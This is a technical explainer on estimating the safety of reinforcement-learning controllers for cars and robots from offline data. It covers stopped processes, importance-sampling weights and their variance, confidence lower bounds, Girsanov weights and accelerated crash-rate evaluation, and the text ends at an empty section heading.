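# Estimating safety from offline data when online conditions differ: reweighting and correcting trajectories in reinforcement learning

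## How safety is estimated from recorded trajectories, and why the records can mislead

Offline safety estimation uses existing records to estimate, before a controller goes into use, how safe it will be. The controller might be the software that steers a car or a robot. The records usually come from something else, such as a human driver, an older version of the software or a simulator. Engineers rely on them to avoid measuring safety by putting an untried controller on the road and counting its accidents. But the records reflect the conditions in which they were made, and the controller may meet different ones.

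Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. Keeping a car in its lane is a simple example.

### States, actions and trajectories

Hoshino, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning*, built such a case in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The state x is a list of fifteen numbers: the car's forward speed, its sideslip angle, its rate of turn, its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading error, and the coordinates of five points on the centre line ahead. The action u is a steering angle together with a throttle setting. Each takes one of five values, so the car has 25 actions to choose from. (The throttle never goes below 0.6, because a car that does not move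 is safe for uninteresting reasons.)

A policy π(u|x) gives the probability of each action u in each state x. The transition model P(x'|x,u) gives the probability of each next state x' after action u in state x. The process is Markov, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car reached the current state. A distribution ρ over starting states, a reward and an episode length of H steps complete the definition of the decision process.

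A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Its probability is a product with one factor for the start and two for every step:

ρ(x₀) · π(u₀|x₀) · P(x₁|x₀,u₀) · π(u₁|x₁) · P(x₂|x₁,u₁) · … · P(x_H|x_{H−1},u_{H−1})

### The safe probability

In the lane-keeping task, the car is safe while it is within one metre of the centre line. The safe probability is the probability that no violation occurs from now to the end of the episode under a given policy. Abate, Prandini and colleagues defined it over a finite horizon in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2008), for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Their example was a building where several rooms must stay within a temperature range with only one heater on at a time. They wrote the safe probability as the expected value of a product with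 one factor per time step. Each factor is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not, so a single unsafe step makes the whole product 0.

Much of the safe reinforcement learning literature limits expected cumulative cost instead of the probability that an episode is safe throughout. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this limit as one of the most popular formulations. If the cost is 1 for each unsafe step, the limit caps the average number of unsafe steps per episode. The same average can go with very different probabilities of safety. Suppose that in ten episodes, one car spends ten steps outside its lane and the other nine cars never leave it. The average is one unsafe step per episode, and the safe probability is 0.9. If every car instead leaves its lane for exactly one step, the average is still one, but the safe probability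 is zero. The survey also notes that the probability of any violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. A cap on the expected number is therefore a cautious substitute for a cap on the probability, and sometimes a very cautious one.

### The stopped process and its recursion

Reinforcement learning algorithms add up rewards, whereas the safe probability is defined by a product of indicators. Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, explain why taking logarithms doesn't resolve this mismatch. The logarithm turns the probability into a sum, but each term is the log probability of being safe at step k given that every earlier step was safe. That term depends on the history, so it cannot be a reward attached to the state at step k. The state could include the whole history, but it would then grow with every step.

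Their solution adds the time remaining to the state and replaces the system with a stopped process, which behaves like the original until its first safety violation and then stays in that unsafe state. The only reward is 1 at the end of the episode if the state is safe at that moment. A trajectory with no violations therefore earns a total of 1 and any other earns 0, so the average total reward equals the probability of staying safe throughout the episode. Without the stopping, a car that crossed the line at step four and was back in its lane by step ten would still earn the reward.

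Jing and Nakahira (2025) use the same construction in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*. The core of their proof is that the stopped copy and the original assign different probabilities only to trajectories that contain a violation, and these trajectories add nothing to the safe probability in either one.

The expected total reward from a state onwards is what reinforcement learning calls a value function, so the usual backward recursion applies. Write k for the number of steps left and P_on for the online statistics, meaning the transition probabilities that the controller will meet in use. Then:

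V(x, 0) = 1 if x is safe, and 0 if it is not

Q(x, k, u) = Σ P_on(x'|x,u) · V(x', k−1), summed over x', if x is safe, and 0 if it is not

V(x, k) = Σ π(u|x) · Q(x, k, u), summed over u

V is the safe probability from a state, and Q is that probability if the controller takes action u now and follows π afterwards. Q is more useful for control because it lets the controller compare actions before the car takes one. Q can be the basis for a safety certificate, which is a condition checked on each action to keep the safe probability above a chosen level.

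Abate and colleagues proved a recursion of this kind in 2008. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, restate it for the failure probability, 1 − V, and note that it is generally intractable for systems with many dimensions. For example, dividing each of the lane-keeping car's fifteen numbers into ten intervals produces 10¹⁵ states, and the recursion has to visit every one of them for each remaining step.

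So in practice one learns a safety function, which approximates the safe probability for a state, or for a state and an action. Hoshino and colleagues trained a neural network to do this for horizons of up to five seconds, looking for the policy with the highest safe probability. Training settled after about 20,000 episodes. The learned function has the right shape, close to 1 in the middle of a straight lane and lower towards the edges, at large heading angles and, in a bend, at higher speeds. But its values differed between repeated training runs, even though the car could leave the simulated road as often as the training required.

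### A system that fails twice as often in use

A learner working from records does not have that simulator. It has only transitions that follow the offline statistics, P_off, so using them in the recursion implicitly replaces P_on with P_off.

The effect appears even in a system with two states, working and failed, and only one action, so the policy plays no part. The system fails with probability 0.01 per step in the data and 0.02 online. With no steps left, a working system has V = 1. Online, V is 0.98 with one step left, 0.98² = 0.9604 with two, and 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 with ten. The same calculation on the data gives 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 with ten steps left.

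| Steps | Safe probability in the data | Safe probability online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.817 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.133 |

An error of one percentage point per step grows to almost nine points over ten steps, so the true chance of failure is 18.3%, nearly double the estimated 9.6%. More data of the same kind will not correct this. With 10,000 recorded episodes, the standard error is about 0.003, so an analyst would report a 0.904 probability of safety with great confidence, even though the true probability is nearly thirty standard errors lower.

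### Four ways in which records differ from use

A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. Each of these can differ between the recorded data and deployment. A fourth kind of mismatch arises when the product leaves something out.

**Another policy chose the actions.** The policy that produced the recorded actions is called the behaviour policy, and often nobody knows it exactly. Suppose that from the same position on the road, a gentle steering correction leads to a failure with probability 0.005 and a sharp one with probability 0.025. A driver who corrects gently three times out of four fails with probability 0.01 per step, while a controller that corrects gently one time in four fails with probability 0.02. These failure probabilities are the same as in the earlier two-state system, but here P(x'|x,u) is the same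 in both cases and only the mix of actions has changed.

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data logged under another, called the behaviour policy. The conditions under which it works, listed in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), include that the behaviour policy gives some probability to the actions the new policy would take, and that nothing outside the recorded history links the choice of action to its outcome. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, would not count the difference between the two policies as a shift in the environment, since a learned policy is supposed to differ from the one that collected the data.

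**The transition probabilities P(x'|x,u) are different.** If the tyres have worn, the road is wet, or the simulator had the friction wrong, the same steering in the same state has different consequences. This mismatch would remain even if the new policy matched the recorded one exactly. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers two decision processes that share their states, actions, rewards and starting distribution and differ only in P. Typically, there is a large data set from the first and a much smaller one from the second.

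**The starting states or the exposure are different.** Exposure means how often the system encounters each kind of situation. Suppose the safe probability is 0.95 for a car that starts on a straight and 0.75 for one that starts in a bend. If nine in ten recorded episodes start on a straight, the records average 0.93. A fleet that starts in bends half the time will average 0.85. Only the average over states has changed; P(x'|x,u) and the safe probability from each state are the same. This is the mildest mismatch in theory, but a safety function trained on few bends will be least accurate where the fleet now spends half its time. The reasoning also works only if the state describes the situation. If the records omit the weather, a rainier season online will look like a change in P.

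**The records omit a confounder, a variable that affected both the action and the outcome.** In a simulated example by Jing and Nakahira, a human driver sees how slippery the road is and brakes harder when it is slippery, but the sensors log only position and speed. The physics is the same in the data and in use at every level of slipperiness. Yet the recorded P_off(x'|x,u) differs from P_on(x'|x,u), because hard braking in the log tends to happen on slippery roads. The two would agree if the driver had ignored the road surface. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that standard off-policy estimates are biased in such cases because they do not separate the effect of the action from that of the hidden factor.

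The data may not show which mismatch is present, or even that there is one. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera is mirrored. The camera reports "left" 70% of the time in both cases, although the starting states and the sensor have both changed. The change can be detected only once the agent moves and its motion appears mirrored. They leave open how to identify the source of a shift from observed data. For now, choosing a correction depends heavily on knowing who or what chose the recorded actions, on what equipment, and with what information.

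### Three meanings of "transform"

Papers on this subject often describe transforming offline data to represent online conditions, which can mean any of three operations. Weighting changes how much each recorded trajectory counts in the average without changing the trajectory itself, and the standard tool for this is the importance weight. Rewriting changes the contents of the trajectories. Correcting the learning equation changes the recursion that computes values from the data, without changing the data.

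Published methods do not always fit just one of these categories. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts earlier work on changed dynamics into methods that build the mismatch into the learning objective, for instance by adjusting the recorded rewards, methods that filter out unsuitable transitions, and methods that generate new ones. Filtering is weighting in which every weight is zero or one. Generating goes further than rewriting, because the learner trains on transitions that nobody recorded. The "Bellman backup" in the title is the recursive step that computes a state's value from the values of possible next states, so changing it counts as correcting the equation.

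The distinction matters in practice because one of the three can easily be mistaken for another. Jing and Nakahira's method first rewrites each recorded trajectory as a trajectory of the stopped process, in which the state repeats after the first violation and every step records the time remaining. The new data set has the right form for learning a safe probability, but it still follows the offline statistics. If we apply the same step to 10,000 records of the two-state system, about 9,044 of them will still end without a failure, which again gives 0.904 instead of 0.817. Jing and Nakahira handle the mismatch separately, in the equation from which they learn Q.

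## Weighting whole trajectories by their likelihood ratio

The two-state system fails twice as often online as in its records, so a recorded failure should count for roughly two and a recorded success for a little less than one. Importance sampling makes this exact by multiplying each trajectory's outcome by an importance weight and then taking an ordinary average. The weight is the trajectory's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the model that produced it.

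### From radiation shields to recorded episodes

Importance sampling dates from the first years of Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer estimates a quantity by averaging many random trials. One early use was calculating how much radiation gets through a shield. Suppose that one particle in a thousand gets through. If a simulation of 10,000 particles uses this true probability, about ten get through, and the estimate has a standard error of about 32%. If the simulation instead makes each particle a hundred times more likely to get through, and counts each one that does as a hundredth of a particle, about a thousand get through and the error drops to 3%. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, presented importance sampling as one of three general ideas for reaching a given accuracy with fewer samples.

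These early users chose a sampling distribution that made the event of interest common. With a log of human driving, the distribution is already fixed. The log contains few failures, and a new controller may fail more often, so the weights have to scale up a few records instead of scaling down many. The same formula can therefore raise the variance instead of lowering it.

*Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) traces importance sampling to two papers from 1949, and its use in off-policy reinforcement learning to *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000). The 2000 paper treated the difference between two policies as a mismatch between distributions.

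### The weight as a product of one-step ratios

Write p_off(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ under the conditions of the records and p_on(τ) for its probability online. Let f(τ) be 1 if the trajectory is safe throughout and 0 if it is not. The safe probability online is the sum of p_on(τ) · f(τ) over all trajectories. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_off(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

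Σ p_on(τ) · f(τ) = Σ p_off(τ) · [p_on(τ) / p_off(τ)] · f(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories drawn from the offline model, with each outcome multiplied by the ratio in brackets, called the importance weight w(τ). The only condition is that p_off(τ) is positive for every safe trajectory that can happen online.

Since each trajectory's probability is a product, so is the weight. With b(u|x) for the behaviour policy and π(u|x) for the new one, it is

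w(τ) = [ρ_on(x₀) / ρ_off(x₀)] · Π [π(u_t|x_t) / b(u_t|x_t)] · [P_on(x_{t+1}|x_t,u_t) / P_off(x_{t+1}|x_t,u_t)]

where Π multiplies over the steps t = 0 to H − 1. The three kinds of ratio correct for different starting states, different actions and different dynamics.

If only the policy has changed, the starting distributions and transition probabilities are the same, so they cancel and the weight reduces to the product of the policy ratios. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) starts from this form. It can be used without knowing how the car responds to the steering, however complicated the physics, as long as the physics stays the same and the log contains everything that influenced both the driver and the outcome.

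If the transition model has changed, its ratios stay in the product, and each recorded transition requires two more probabilities, one under P_off and one under P_on. Engineers who built the simulator that produced the data may know P_off, but they rarely know P_on. If they did, they could simulate the online system directly. The example below assumes both are known, and later methods estimate the ratios from data.

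The policy ratios also require b(u|x), which a human driver cannot supply. Precup and colleagues' tree backup method learns values without these probabilities. At each step, it uses the recorded outcome for the action taken and current value estimates for the other actions, then weights them all by the new policy's probabilities. Tree backup corrects the learning equation and leaves the data unweighted, so its accuracy during learning depends on those estimates.

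### The two-state system, reweighted

The failure probability per step is 0.01 in the data and 0.02 online, so a step without a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.990, and a step with a failure has a ratio of 0.02/0.01 = 2. A trajectory that is safe for all ten steps therefore gets the weight (0.98/0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 0.903. One that fails at step k, after k − 1 safe steps, gets the weight 2 · (0.98/0.99)^(k−1). After a failure, the system stays where it is under both models, so each remaining step has a ratio of 1.

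| Trajectory | Probability in the data | Weight | Probability online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for ten steps | 0.9044 | 0.903 | 0.8171 |
| Fails at step 1 | 0.0100 | 2.000 | 0.0200 |
| Fails at step 5 | 0.0096 | 1.920 | 0.0184 |
| Fails at step 10 | 0.0091 | 1.825 | 0.0167 |
| Fails at any step | 0.0956 | 1.913 on average | 0.1829 |

Of 10,000 records, about 9,044 are safe. Multiplying that count by the weight 0.903 and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.817, the correct probability of safety online. The 956 failures now make up 18.3% of the total weight. Without weights, the same data gave 0.904.

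### How the weights spread out

The weights average 1 under the offline model, as long as every online trajectory can occur in the data. Precision depends on how far they spread around that average, and the usual measure of this spread is the mean squared weight, E[w²]. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size of n trajectories at n / E[w²]. In the example above, E[w²] is 1.09, so 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 9,200.

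Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that a modest mismatch at each step becomes severe over a long episode. If the one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed, their mean squares multiply, so the mean squared weight over H steps is the one-step value raised to the power H.

Take a larger change, with a failure probability of 0.01 per step in the data and 0.10 online, and suppose first that someone repairs the system at once after every failure and the episode runs on. For one step,

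E[r²] = 0.99 · (0.90/0.99)² + 0.01 · (0.10/0.01)² ≈ 0.818 + 1 = 1.818

Over ten steps this becomes 1.818¹⁰ ≈ 395, and 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 25. If the episode stops at its first failure, the calculation changes. A safe trajectory collects ten factors of 0.818, one that fails at step k collects only k − 1 of them and a single factor of 1, and the total is

0.818¹⁰ + (1 + 0.818 + … + 0.818⁹) ≈ 4.9

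The effective sample size is now about 2,040. Stopping at the first failure loses no information about safety, because that failure already makes the episode unsafe. Each later failure would only multiply the weight by ten. The benefit of stopping grows quickly with the horizon. Over 100 steps, the mean squared weight is about 10²⁶ if the system continues after a failure and 5.5 if it stops.

An analyst with only the records may not notice the problem. In the version where trajectories continue after a failure, those with five or more failures contribute about three quarters of the mean squared weight, but a set of 10,000 records almost never contains one. Such a set contains about one trajectory with three failures, whose weight is 513. The mean squared weight computed from the set is near 40 instead of 395, which makes the effective sample size look about ten times larger than it is.

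The effective sample size describes the weights as a whole, so a particular estimate can be much better or worse than it implies. In the stopped version, every safe trajectory has the same weight, 0.386, so adding up the weighted successes gives the safe probability of 0.349 with a standard error of only about 0.001. Adding up the weighted failures from the same 10,000 records gives the complementary probability of 0.651 with a standard error of about 0.02. Either sum can be used to estimate the safe probability, but the sum over successes is eighteen times as precise.

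Stopping helps much less when the weights vary among the safe trajectories, as they do when the policy has changed. For example, if the driver corrects gently three times out of four and the controller does so one time in four, each gentle correction multiplies the weight by 1/3 and each sharp one by 3. The most common ten-step record has eight gentle corrections and two sharp ones, and its weight is about 0.001. A record with ten sharp corrections would have a weight of 59,049. About 35 records in 10,000 contain seven or more sharp corrections, and if we ignore the few early failures, those 35 should carry 78% of the total weight. Even with stopping, the mean squared weight is about 3,900, so 10,000 records have an effective sample size of less than three.

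Yet the risk per step rises from 0.01 to 0.02, just as it did in the two-state system, where 10,000 records were worth 9,200. The extra variance comes entirely from tracking the actions. Eight gentle corrections and eight sharp ones lead to nearly the same outcomes, but the weights of their records differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, give the general form of this argument. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of one term per step. If the terms are independent, the sum approaches a normal distribution, so the weight approaches a log-normal distribution, whose variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. To avoid this, they compare how often each policy visits each state at each step, instead of comparing whole trajectories. Their method requires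 records that show the state.

### Reducing the variance, and what it costs

Precup and colleagues observed that a reward at step k cannot depend on what happens afterwards, so its weight only has to include the ratios up to that step. They proved that the resulting per-decision estimator is unbiased, like the ordinary estimator. They tested it and several related methods on 100 randomly built decision processes, each with 100 non-terminal states and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time, and the behaviour policy chose it either 50% or 20%. The new methods improved on one-step learning and on weighting whole episodes.

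Whether per-decision weighting helps estimate the probability of staying safe depends on how that probability is written. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the per-decision weight contains every ratio and is the same as the whole-trajectory weight. If the estimate instead sums the probabilities of a first failure at step 1, step 2 and so on, each term needs only the ratios up to its own step. Omitting the later ratios is what reduced the mean squared weight from 395 to 4.9.

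Self-normalising the weights means dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records. Precup and colleagues call this weighted importance sampling. Dividing by the number of records can give an estimated probability above 1. In the two-state system, a failure recorded at the first step has weight 2, so if it is the only record, the estimated failure probability is 200%. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate from exceeding 1 and reduces the effect of a very large weight, because that weight also appears in the denominator.

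Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a bias. With only one record, the weight cancels and the estimate equals that record's outcome, so the average over many such estimates is 0.904, the uncorrected offline value. The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of records. In the two-state system it is about 0.0015 with 100 records and negligible with 10,000. Unfortunately, it pulls the estimate back towards the offline value, and it is larger when the effective sample size is small.

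Truncation caps each weight at a chosen value c. This limits the variance, but the capped weights no longer average 1, and more data will not remove the resulting bias. Capping can only lower the estimate of a non-negative quantity, so the system may look less safe if one weights safe trajectories and safer if one weights failures. In the stopped system with failure rates of 0.01 and 0.10, a cap of 5 does not affect the safe trajectories, whose weight is 0.386, but it cuts the weights of early failures, which run up to 10. The estimated safe probability therefore stays at 0.349, while the failure probability estimated from weighted failures falls from 0.651 to 0.468, which on its own would make the system look considerably safer than it is.

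### Lower bounds on performance

A downward bias is harmless if the aim is a lower bound. Thomas and colleagues used this observation to build a method that computes a lower bound on a new policy's expected return, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, before anyone runs the policy. Their returns lie between 0 and 1. If the return is 1 for a safe episode and 0 for any other, the result is a lower bound on the probability that an episode is safe.

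Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound by subtracting from the sample mean a margin proportional to the largest value a single observation could take. This works for the two-state system because no safe trajectory has a weight above 0.904. With 10,000 records, the margin is 0.011 and the 95% lower bound is 0.806.

Hoeffding's inequality fails badly when the possible weights are large. Thomas and colleagues tested it on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with episodes of at most 20 steps. They calculated an upper bound of about 10^9.4 on the weighted return, but the largest value among 100,000 simulated trajectories was about 316, and the mean was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative.

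Their solution caps the weighted returns. With a single cap c, n trajectories, sample mean Ȳ and sample variance V of the capped values, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is

Ȳ − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The formula now contains the cap c instead of the largest possible weight. Lowering the cap reduces the last two terms but also lowers Ȳ. The cap must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the method chooses it on one twentieth of the trajectories and computes the bound on the rest. For mountain car, the best cap was around 100, which makes the last term only about 0.009.

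| Method | 95% lower bound, mountain car |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein (uses the sample variance) | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the whole sample distribution) | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

A bound of 0.154 against a mean of 0.191 is useful, but it required 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The guarantee also covers only sampling error. It assumes that the policy ratios are correct and that the dynamics in use are the same as in the data. If the dynamics changed, the guarantee would no longer hold, but the calculation would still give the same bound.

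### Transitions that the data cannot contain

All of this assumes that whatever can happen online could also have happened in the data. The assumption fails when there is a support gap, which can arise because the behaviour policy never took some action or because the recorded system could not make some transition.

Suppose that half of the online failures in the two-state system are burst tyres, and that the recorded cars had tyres that could not burst. Each online step then leads to a skid with probability 0.01, a burst with probability 0.01, and neither with probability 0.98. The data contain only skids, also with probability 0.01 per step. Safe trajectories still have a weight of 0.903 and a weighted share of 0.817. But the weighted share of failures is 0.091, half the true 0.183, because the data contain no bursts to reweight, however many trajectories are recorded.

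The two shares now add up to 0.909, and the missing 0.091 is the online probability of the trajectories that the data cannot contain. An average weight well below 1 is therefore a useful warning of such a gap, but it does not prove that there is one, because the average also tends to fall short when a few trajectories that the data could contain have very large weights and happen not to appear in the sample. Self-normalising removes the warning and makes the estimate worse, changing it from 0.817 to 0.817/0.909 = 0.899, which is nearly the uncorrected value.

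Thomas and colleagues show that their lower bound remains valid when some actions are missing from the data. The missing trajectories contribute nothing to the estimate, which is equivalent to giving them the lowest possible return. When estimating the probability of safety, this is cautious because it counts every missing trajectory as a failure. Estimating the probability of failure by weighting the failed trajectories would instead count the missing ones as safe.

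Chen and colleagues argue in their survey of trajectory ratios that a gap destroys identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would give only upper and lower bounds on the answer. The burst tyres fit this description if nobody knows how often tyres burst online. The survey overstates the problem when it says that a gap at a single step makes the two trajectory models mutually singular, so that they have essentially no trajectories in common. In the example, trajectories with 91% of the online probability can still occur in the data, and their weights are correct. The gap rules out a complete reweighting, but a partial one can still give a valid lower bound on safety.

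### The ratio in continuous time

Robots and vehicles move continuously, and engineers often describe them with stochastic differential equations. In one dimension such an equation can take the form

dx = f(x) dt + G(x) u dt + σ dW

Over a short time dt, the state moves by f dt on its own and by G u dt because of the control. These predictable movements make up the drift. The last term is the noise, which is σ times a Gaussian variable with variance dt. An uncontrolled system has the same equation without the G u dt term.

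If we cut time into short steps, the earlier product of ratios still applies. Each ratio divides one Gaussian density by another with the same spread and a mean shifted by G u dt. The result is exp(k dW − ½k² dt), where k = G u / σ is the strength of the control relative to the noise and dW is the noise in the uncontrolled run. Multiplying the steps together adds up the exponents:

w = exp( ∫ k dW − ½ ∫ k² dt )

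Girsanov's theorem gives the importance weight this form. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that the theorem expresses the ratio of two path distributions in terms of the difference in their drift. The variance grows in the same way here. For a constant k over a time T, the mean squared weight is exp(k²T), which is about 22,000 when k = 1 and T = 10.

The two systems must also have the same noise. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) states the theorem for two processes with an identical noise coefficient and starting distribution, and adds conditions that make the weights average 1. The noise must match because its level can be calculated from a single continuous path. The squares of the path's small movements add up to σ²T as the steps become finer, so a path with σ = 1 cannot have come from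 a system with σ = 1.1. Recording at fixed intervals makes the problem less obvious but doesn't solve it. If the noise is 10% stronger online, a typical record of 1,000 steps has a weight of about 0.0002, and one of 10,000 steps has a weight of about 10⁻³⁷. Trajectories from one system therefore can't be reweighted to represent the other, even if the positions of the two systems at any single moment overlap almost completely.

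Where the noise does match, the weight lets us use runs of the uncontrolled system to estimate how often a controlled one fails. Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, make this estimate without constructing the controller. Among controllers whose failure probability stays below a limit Δ, they look for the one with the lowest expected cost. The cost includes the effort of control, a running cost V that depends on the state, a final cost ψ for runs that stay safe, and a penalty η for leaving the safe region.

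Their key assumption is that the noise enters through the same channels as the control, and that control effort is cheap in the directions where the noise is strong, in a fixed proportion λ. Under this assumption the Girsanov ratio for the optimal controller simplifies to exp(−S/λ) divided by its average, where S is the cost of the uncontrolled run without any control effort. The controller u has dropped out. The estimate then takes four steps:

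1. Simulate many runs without control, each until it leaves the safe region or the time is up.
2. Add up the cost S of each run, including the penalty η if it failed.
3. Give each run the weight exp(−S/λ).
4. Divide the total weight of the failed runs by the total weight of all runs.

This is a self-normalised estimate. Suppose half of the uncontrolled runs fail, all other costs are equal, and η is twice λ. Each failed run then has e⁻² ≈ 0.135 times the weight of a safe one, and the optimal controller's failure probability is 0.135 / 1.135 ≈ 0.12. If that is above the limit, the algorithm raises the penalty and recalculates with the new weights.

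The shortcut is valid only for the controller that is optimal for this matched cost. Any other controller requires the full Girsanov formula and the value of k along every run. The runs come from a simulator, so the weights correct for the change from no control to optimal control within a single model. If the real robot's dynamics differ from the simulator's, the estimate does not account for the difference.

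With a simulator, we can again choose what to sample, as Kahn and Marshall could. Uncontrolled runs can be a poor choice, because most may end far from the goal and receive almost no weight. *Path Integral Control for Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2024) considers systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, and samples from a reasonably good controller instead. A Girsanov weight corrects for that choice, so the expected value stays the same.

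Sampling copes better with many state variables than a grid does. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, compared the two on a point robot avoiding an obstacle in a plane. Each update of the penalty took about 3 seconds by sampling with 100,000 simulated paths, and 20 seconds on a grid of 96 by 96 points. For models with four and five state variables, Patil used only sampling because the grid would have required too much computation.

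Even with correct weights, the estimate is wrong if the simulation misses failures. Modali and Tanaka (2026), in *Higher-Order Approximation of Exit Functionals in Sampling-Based Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, studied this error using the same weighted estimate. A standard fixed-step simulation checks the robot's position only at the end of each step, so a robot that clips the corner of an obstacle between two checks counts as safe. They simulated a wheeled robot in a narrow passage for seven seconds, with a limit of 10% on the failure probability. The controller based on the standard method failed in 13.4% of 1,000 test episodes. A method that takes shorter steps near the boundary reduced this to 10.5%. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the first result is clearly above the limit and the second is consistent with it.

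## Estimating crash risk by reweighting driving data, since 2016

Since 2016, researchers have applied importance weights to road traffic in two ways. Accelerated evaluation estimates how often a new automated car would crash by simulating surrounding traffic that deliberately behaves more dangerously than real traffic, then giving each simulated crash less weight to correct for the change. A dynamic benchmark estimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove where and when driverless cars do, by changing how much each real crash record counts. It corrects only for exposure, meaning differences in where and when the driving happens.

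### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

Estimating crash risk by counting real crashes takes a very long time. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, calculated that an average American driver has one police-reported crash in 38 years. Because a rate estimated from only a few crashes is very uncertain, a plain simulation has to produce about 41 crashes, however rare they are, to get within 20% of the true rate with 80% confidence.

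Zhao and colleagues studied one situation, a slower car changing lanes and cutting in front of an automated one. They took about 174,000 cut-ins from 1.3 million miles of recorded driving by cars from Ann Arbor, Michigan. Three numbers describe each cut-in: the speed of the car cutting in, the gap between the two cars, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. They fitted a statistical model to these numbers and used it to generate cut-ins for a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking.

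The accelerated version draws from a distribution with more dangerous cut-ins. As in the radiation-shield calculation, the more the tester has increased the frequency of a kind of cut-in, the less each resulting crash counts. For the car under test, other drivers are part of the transition model, so the weight is a ratio of transition probabilities. The tester specified both distributions and can therefore calculate this ratio exactly. The model draws each cut-in only once, so the weight is not a long product of ratios.

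The best possible sampling distribution would generate nothing but crashes, in their natural proportions. Every crash would then have the same weight, equal to the crash probability, and a single simulation would give the answer. But constructing this distribution requires knowing the crash probability in advance. Zhao and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method:

1. Simulate 500 cut-ins from the current sampling distribution.
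2. Weight the ones that end in a crash back to ordinary traffic.
3. Move the sampling distribution so that its average gap and time to collision, both expressed as inverses, match those of the weighted crashes.
4. Repeat until the distribution settles.

For crashes, the search shortened the times to collision and left the gaps almost unchanged, which makes sense because the emergency brake reacts to the time to collision. For conflicts, in which the automated car only comes too close, it shortened the gaps and left the times to collision almost unchanged.

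| Event | Ordinary driving needed | Accelerated driving needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

Much of this gain comes from skipping the uneventful driving between cut-ins, which averages 7.6 miles, rather than from weighting. For conflicts, the plain simulation needed 5,900 cut-ins and the accelerated one 364, so weighting accounts for a factor of 16 and skipping for the remaining factor of about 170. If skipping saves about as much for crashes, weighting accounts for a factor of about 70 there. The accelerated and plain simulations converged to the same rates.

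They agree because both use the same fitted model, which has to describe events that the records barely contain. By these figures, the simulated car crashes in about one cut-in in 150,000, so perhaps one of the 174,000 recorded cut-ins would have caused a crash. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential curve and a Pareto curve fitted the inverse of the time to collision about equally well, and chose the exponential for simplicity. Such a choice can greatly change the estimated probability of rare events. For example, a Pareto curve with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.1 gives cumulative probabilities within 2.5 percentage points of the exponential's everywhere, but makes values above twelve times the mean 34 times as likely. Under the exponential, such values occur about once in 160,000 draws.

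A companion study, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016), extends the method to one car following another. It fits a model of the lead car to 163,332 recorded episodes. In the model, the car's acceleration at each step depends on its current acceleration and speed, plus Gaussian noise. The accelerated version shifts the mean of the acceleration at every step, so the weight is a product of ratios of Gaussian densities, like a discrete-time version of the Girsanov weight. This shortened the tests by a factor of 300 to 100,000.

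### Changing only the critical moments

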